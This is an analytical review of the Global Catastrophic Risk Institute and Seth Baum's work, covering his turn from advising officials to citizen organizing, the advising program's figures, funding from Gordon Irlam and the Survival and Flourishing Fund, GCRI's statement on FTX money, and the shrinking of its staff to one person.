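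The articles on war come closest to what Baum had in mind in 2022. In February 2026 he warned that although the risk of nuclear escalation in Ukraine might seem low, there were signs it could change. In March he wrote about the war in Iran and what it could mean for nuclear proliferation, AI and climate change. A specialist in only one of these subjects would be less likely to connect them. That month GCRI also published a symposium in which invited experts discussed whether people should pursue world peace and how they might do so.

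Baum now writes far more commentary than he did in 2022, but each article probably reaches fewer people. All 16 pieces in the table's last row appeared in GCRI's own series. The institute can publish there quickly and at any length, but most of the series' readers probably already follow the subject. Baum's stated purpose in 2022 was to help the public understand catastrophic risk, and one article for the BBC might do more toward that than several in GCRI's series.

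### From advising officials to organizing citizens

GCRI used to be careful to stay out of party politics. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, it held many private conversations about how people in the field should handle partisanship. It concluded that nonpartisanship was still important, because people often expect outside analysts to be neutral and taking sides can make outreach less effective.

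In a July 2026 statement on his website, Baum wrote that his own career had in some respects contributed to the decline of American democracy. He and other risk experts had mostly given politically neutral advice directly to government officials. He still values much of that work, but he now thinks this approach "cuts ordinary citizens out of the policy process" and does nothing to build the political strength people need when officials go wrong. GCRI's 2022 work on the NIST framework and the White House plan closely fits his description.

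Baum's solution is to help citizens organize and campaign for better policies. This goes well beyond the public engagement he proposed in 2022, which mainly involved experts explaining things to an audience. He argues that organized citizens can help elect better politicians, press them to vote for better laws and build the civic groups that put those laws into practice. Experts would still have a role, because the results depend on what citizens fight for, and technical knowledge can inform that. He thinks citizens who oppose nuclear power, for example, are fighting for the wrong thing, and he attributes their opposition to mistaken beliefs about the risks of different energy sources.

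He gives three examples of success. In the 1980s, Americans across the country campaigned for nuclear arms control and better relations with the Soviet Union. He says their campaign helped end the Cold War and may have prevented a nuclear war. In the 2010s, climate advocates fell short with a strategy aimed at political insiders, then succeeded after involving the grassroots. In 2026, public opposition to data centers was changing policy and hurting AI companies' business models.

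The examples make Baum's view plausible but do not prove it. Many things contributed to the end of the Cold War, including changes inside the Soviet Union, and it is hard to say how much American campaigners added. The climate case is more useful because he compares two strategies on the same issue, though political conditions may have changed between them. GCRI's earlier research on facial recognition also gives his view some support because companies stopped selling the technology to the police only after huge street protests. The data center case is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk because people can oppose a data center over noise or electricity prices, and stopping one may just move it to another town.

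Others in the field had already called for more democracy. *Democratising Risk* urged scholars of existential risk to be open about their moral and empirical assumptions and to "democratise" the field's judgement. That proposal was about how experts reach their conclusions, while Baum is more concerned with who has the power to act on them.

One objection to Baum's approach is that experts still need to talk to more officials. *The bottleneck is political will not research* agrees with him that good policies already exist and that governments lack the will to adopt them, but it attributes this to ignorance. It estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. If that is true, talking to them directly could be very valuable, and a tiny institute can arrange a few conversations much more easily than it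 can build a movement. But if officials understand the risk and ignore it because companies lobby them or voters don't care, another briefing will do little. Baum's May 2026 article on political corruption suggests that he worries more about the influence of money. The reason for inaction may differ from one official to another, in which case both approaches could be useful.

It may also be difficult to organize people around the threat of catastrophe. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* reports that messages centered on existential risk from AI have not produced sustained public mobilization. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see little in warnings of extinction that relates to their own lives. They become more concerned about AI when the message is about nearer harms, such as losing jobs.

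*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares public support for two campaigns. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk from AI, held its largest protest in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came. Around the same time, a petition against a proposed data center in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a protest. Even so, that many signatures in a small town suggests that local disputes motivate more people than extinction risk does.

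Baum could accept most of this. He describes his current research as trying to improve living conditions for ordinary Americans while addressing catastrophic risk, and in January 2026 he wrote about findings that many Americans already see the status quo as catastrophic. In a 2015 paper he had argued for appealing to what decision-makers care about rather than to theories about the far future. But a movement built on jobs and electricity bills may settle for gains on those issues. Campaigners could win every local fight over data centers without affecting the most dangerous AI research.

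As part of a 501(c)(3) charity, GCRI would also face legal limits if it tried to do this itself. US law bars such charities from supporting or opposing candidates, although it allows them some lobbying. GCRI can study how citizens organize and give advocates good information, but it cannot campaign to elect the better politicians Baum wants. The democracy work he lists so far is seven articles, only one of them mainly about organizing.

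## Advising, fellowships, funding and staff

GCRI supports its community mainly through the Advising and Collaboration Program, a yearly open call for anyone who wants advice or a joint project. The 2022 round was the fourth.

### How the advising program works

GCRI starts each round by posting the call online, and people only have to send a short email to take part. In an earlier call on the Effective Altruism Forum, Robert de Neufville, then GCRI's director of communications, asked people to describe their background, their interests and what they hoped to gain. He said GCRI had some preference for people in the Americas, for logistical reasons, and no money to pay collaborators.

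GCRI's staff then try to speak with each person by video or phone. Afterwards they may introduce the person to other participants or to professionals they know. A few participants later work with GCRI on a project. At the end of most years, GCRI names some of its collaborators as fellows in recognition of their work with the institute. Most of the 2021 fellows and two of the four 2022 fellows had come through the advising program.

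| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries | 96 | 73 | 50 | – |
| People GCRI spoke to | 81 | 48 or 54 | 43 | 23 |
| Share of inquirers reached | 84% | 66% or 74% | 86% | – |
| Introductions | 44 | 22 | 54 | 16 |
| Fellows | 12 | 4 | Apparently none | 3 |

The 2022 column has two figures because GCRI published both. GCRI wrote in its annual report that it spoke with 54 of the 73 people who responded, but its *Summary of the 2022 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2022) gives 48 people and 54 calls. The summary is probably right because it counts people and calls separately, and the annual report most likely gives the number of calls as the number of people. By either figure, GCRI spoke with a smaller share of inquirers than in 2021.

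The steep drop from 2021 followed an unusually busy year. GCRI wrote at the time that its 96 inquiries were 25 percent more than in any earlier year and that it had spoken to over twice as many people. The previous records must therefore have been about 77 inquiries and no more than 40 people. Compared with those, GCRI received an ordinary number of inquiries in 2022 and spoke to a relatively large number of people.

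People wrote to GCRI from at least 26 countries in 2022, including Rwanda, Nepal and the Philippines, though most were in the United States or Britain. The largest group, 17 people, wanted to learn about global catastrophic risk in general. Eleven were interested in AI ethics and ten in AI policy. Only five named nuclear security, even though Russia had invaded Ukraine a few months earlier. GCRI's annual report describes most participants as interested in AI ethics, AI policy or nuclear war risk, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.

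About half the participants in 2023 wanted careers in AI governance (GCRI, 2023). That may be why GCRI made many more introductions that year, since people with the same interest are easy to introduce to one another. It also held three group calls. The number of inquiries fell again, but this is weak evidence about demand because the 2023 call was open for eight weeks and the 2022 call for five months.

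GCRI doesn't report what participants did later, such as whether they found jobs in the field or stayed in touch with the people they met. Six people gave testimonials in 2021, but satisfied participants are the most likely to give them. Everyone who writes to GCRI is already interested in the subject, so some would have entered the field without its help.

GCRI expected its 2021 collaborations to lead to several co-authored papers, some of them with early-career researchers. These papers are hard to identify in Baum's curriculum vitae of May 2025, which marks co-authors who were his advisees, assistants or interns but marks none on journal articles published after 2018. Participants may have published without him, or he may not count them as advisees.

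The best argument for the program is that calls take little time, and one participant who went on to do important work could justify a great many of them. Baum writes in *Bio* that over 300 people took part in seven years. That total is plausible given the yearly figures, but a donor can't tell from it whether any of them went on to do important work.

### Mentoring and a statement on pluralism

GCRI staff also help with programs that other organizations run. In 2022 McKenna Fitzgerald, its deputy director, mentored women, non-binary and transgender people through Magnify Mentoring. She also began mentoring for Women of Color Advancing Peace, Security, and Conflict Transformation and supporting the organization itself. GCRI helped with mentoring at the Swiss and Cambridge existential risk initiatives, and in July Baum spoke at the opening of the Swiss initiative's summer research program.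 In 2021 GCRI had used its contacts to find mentors for both initiatives, a similar one at Stanford and the Legal Priorities Project.

Mentoring in other organizations' programs may be a better use of a tiny institute's time than building its own. The other organizations recruit the students and run the courses, while GCRI supplies experienced mentors. But GCRI doesn't say how many people it mentored, so this work is even harder to assess than the advising calls.

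GCRI's statement on pluralism is about the field as a whole. In it, GCRI argues that considering a range of views helps people understand global catastrophic risk and find constructive ways to reduce it. The range of views in GCRI's own publications prompted the statement. Those publications include an ecocentric case for spreading life across the universe, so GCRI has a practical reason to say that its authors need not all agree.

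After a workshop in May 2023, researchers from several institutions went further than GCRI. In a *statement on pluralism in existential risk studies* (2023), they said the field had not yet achieved the pluralism it needed and committed themselves to bringing it about. GCRI had made its case first, but that doesn't mean it influenced them. *Democratising Risk* had raised related concerns before either statement.

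GCRI encouraged people from underrepresented groups to answer its open calls, but it acknowledges on its staff page that its team "lacks demographic diversity". The page refers readers to a January 2023 statement on the subject, made just after Andrea Owe left.

### The budget and the main donors

In December 2022 GCRI had an annual budget of about $350,000 and enough reserves to last through early 2024. It asked donors only for enough money to continue at its current size, though it would have valued the chance to expand. A year earlier, with a budget of about $400,000, it had hoped to grow.

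GCRI had once been far more ambitious. When Gordon Irlam gave it $250,000 for work in 2019, GCRI called the gift a major first step toward raising $1.5 million, which would let it start expanding. Its next priority was to employ Barrett full-time.

Irlam kept giving, and GCRI announced $200,000 from him for AI work in 2022, equal to about 57 percent of the $350,000 budget. The projects it funded included support for the "talent pools" in AI and global catastrophic risk. GCRI credits Irlam with making the 2022 advising program possible, though his gifts were for AI and the program was open to people working on any risk.

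The other large source was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which evaluates grant applications for donors, mainly the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. The table combines the fund's list of grants from 2022 onward with the major gifts in Baum's CV.

| Year | Gordon Irlam | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $310,000 | – |
| 2019 | $250,000 | – |
| 2020 | – | $140,000 |
| 2021 | $200,000 | $257,000 |
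| 2022 | $200,000 | $15,000 |
| 2023 | – | – |
| 2024 | – | $53,000 |

The table probably leaves out some smaller grants, because its figures add up to $412,000, while EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute* gives the fund's total as nearly $450,000 as of June 2022. The years are also approximate, because Baum lists Irlam's last gift under 2022, while GCRI's annual report dates the funding to late 2021.

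Even so, the decline is clear. The fund's $15,000 grant to GCRI was the third smallest of the 32 it recommended in the first half of 2022, and the largest was over $1.2 million. GCRI does not appear in the fund's lists for 2025 or 2026, although the fund expected to distribute more than $63 million in its main 2026 round. GCRI may not have applied. The sharp fall came months before FTX collapsed, so the collapse doesn't explain GCRI's difficulty in raising money.

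GCRI had enough money for about a year at the end of 2021 and slightly more than a year at the end of 2022. During 2022 it must therefore have either raised roughly a year's budget or spent much less than planned. Irlam's gift and the fund's grant account for at most $215,000. Smaller donors may have given the rest, but because GCRI is a project inside another charity, it publishes no accounts that would show whether they did.

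### GCRI and the FTX money

After FTX collapsed, Baum, Barrett and Fitzgerald signed a statement on the ethics of funding sources. They began by disclosing GCRI's dealings with the FTX Future Fund, the company's grantmaking arm. The fund had rejected a proposal that GCRI sent in March 2022. In September someone asked whether GCRI was interested in a project with Future Fund money, and GCRI declined because the project was a poor fit. GCRI never received anything from the fund.

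GCRI admitted that it had never considered whether the money might be inappropriate, and that it should have been more cautious. It could not have predicted the collapse, but it thought there had been reasons for care. Cryptocurrency is volatile, can hurt ordinary investors who don't understand the risks, and has links to crime and environmental damage. The field also had a precedent in Ben Delo, an earlier donor who had made his money in cryptocurrency and stopped being a funder when the US Department of Justice charged him with failing to prevent money laundering. Delo had ties to the Future Fund's staff, who in GCRI's view had done many good things "but should not be blindly trusted".

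Some of this is hindsight. Most of the warning signs were about the cryptocurrency industry, and GCRI thinks that refusing all money from it would be too strong a response. If GCRI had looked into the Future Fund in March, it might have hesitated, but it probably wouldn't have discovered what was wrong at FTX, which professional investors had missed. GCRI still deserves credit for the admission, because few people would have known about the rejected proposal if it had kept quiet.

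If the proposal had succeeded, GCRI would have had to stop spending the money and prepare to return it, possibly through clawbacks, in which a bankrupt company's administrators recover its earlier payments. Some of GCRI's colleagues were doing this, with considerable harm to their organizations and personal lives.

GCRI also warned about reputation laundering, in which a donor gains respectability by supporting a good cause and uses it to go on harming others. Its example is Jeffrey Epstein, who offered money to scientists after he was known to be a sex offender. Some scientists accepted the money, while others refused it. GCRI argued that even anonymous gifts could help rehabilitate him, presumably because the recipients and their colleagues would know where the money came from.

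A respectable donor can still have a conflict of interest if it wants the research to reach a particular conclusion. GCRI gives the example of fossil fuel companies that pay for climate research. It doesn't discuss the closest parallel in its own field, which would be money from AI companies or their owners. In 2015 GCRI received $100,000 for research on artificial superintelligence, and Baum lists Elon Musk among the sources. Musk co-founded OpenAI at the end of that year. Checking donors before accepting their gifts wouldn't catch conflicts of interest that they acquire later.

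GCRI made four commitments:

1. It will favor donors who don't raise these problems.
2. It will examine donors in proportion to the amount they may give, since it can't investigate everyone who donates through its website.
3. It will refuse money that poses significant risks or ethical issues.
4. It will work with others to keep standards high across the field.

GCRI gives no exact rule for when to refuse money. The institute, whose staff ethicist was about to leave, says it will use its best judgment "as risk analysts and ethicists" and can't promise always to be right. It argues that reasonable people can disagree and that the answer depends on the organization. Amnesty International refuses money from governments because it campaigns on human rights, whereas GCRI is happy to accept it. Baum lists $185,000 from the US Department of Homeland Security between 2013 and 2016.

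Amnesty's policy has the advantage, though, that outsiders can check whether Amnesty follows it. GCRI's policy leaves the decision to people whose salaries may depend on it, and the temptation to accept a gift is greatest when one donor supplies half the budget. Irlam's gifts raise no problem of the kind GCRI describes. But an institute with few large donors would lose a lot of money by refusing one, and a firm rule written in advance might have made refusal easier.

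### From five people to one

At its largest, GCRI had five people on its core team: Baum, Barrett, de Neufville, Fitzgerald and Owe. Baum dates this to 2021 and 2022, but de Neufville was due to leave in December 2021, so the team can't have stayed that size far into 2022. De Neufville had worked with GCRI since 2013 and been its director of communications since 2016. At about the same time as his departure, GCRI promoted Fitzgerald from project manager to deputy director and decided to "let the dust settle" before hiring anyone else.

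Owe left at the end of 2022. She had come to GCRI as an intern in 2018, while studying for a master's in philosophy, and joined the staff full-time in 2021. In two years she contributed to six publications on ethics. After Fitzgerald left, only Baum and Barrett remained. Fitzgerald had led GCRI's 2020 survey of AGI projects and helped run the advising program, which Baum now leads.

Barrett followed in late 2024. Baum explains in *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor* that the government job prevented Barrett from continuing as director of research, so this departure, at least, was not due to GCRI's finances. Barrett's departure left Baum as the only member of the core team.

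Baum was unusually frank about this in the GCRI report for 2024. He thought five people was already "a rather small size" for a decade-old organization. He partly blamed the field's preference for work on single risks, but also wrote that GCRI could have done a lot differently. He had spent much of 2024 trying to improve the institute's position, which included doing many things he "should have done a long time ago". He didn't name them, so other small organizations can't learn much from his mistakes.

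The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants give some reason to doubt that the field's preference for single risks explains much. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which works on food supplies after several kinds of catastrophe, received $1,159,000 in the first half of 2023. Global Shield, a policy group concerned with global catastrophic risk in general, received $424,000 in 2024, eight times as much as GCRI, and had the same fiscal sponsor. Donors evidently would fund work across several risks, though perhaps more readily when an organization had one well-defined job. GCRI's broad program of research, advice and public comment may have been harder to raise money for.

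Baum decided against disbanding GCRI because he still saw a need for an independent institute working across all the risks. He also thought that being small made GCRI more agile, although it imposed "profound limitations". He did not guarantee that the new approach would succeed.

GCRI probably still had one staff member in 2026. In January its old website listed only Baum as staff, alongside senior advisers such as Gary Ackerman, a security scholar at the University at Albany, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. That page may have been out of date, since GCRI was moving to a new site. Baum still works with people outside the institute, and he wrote an August 2026 report on militaries and catastrophic risk with four co-authors.
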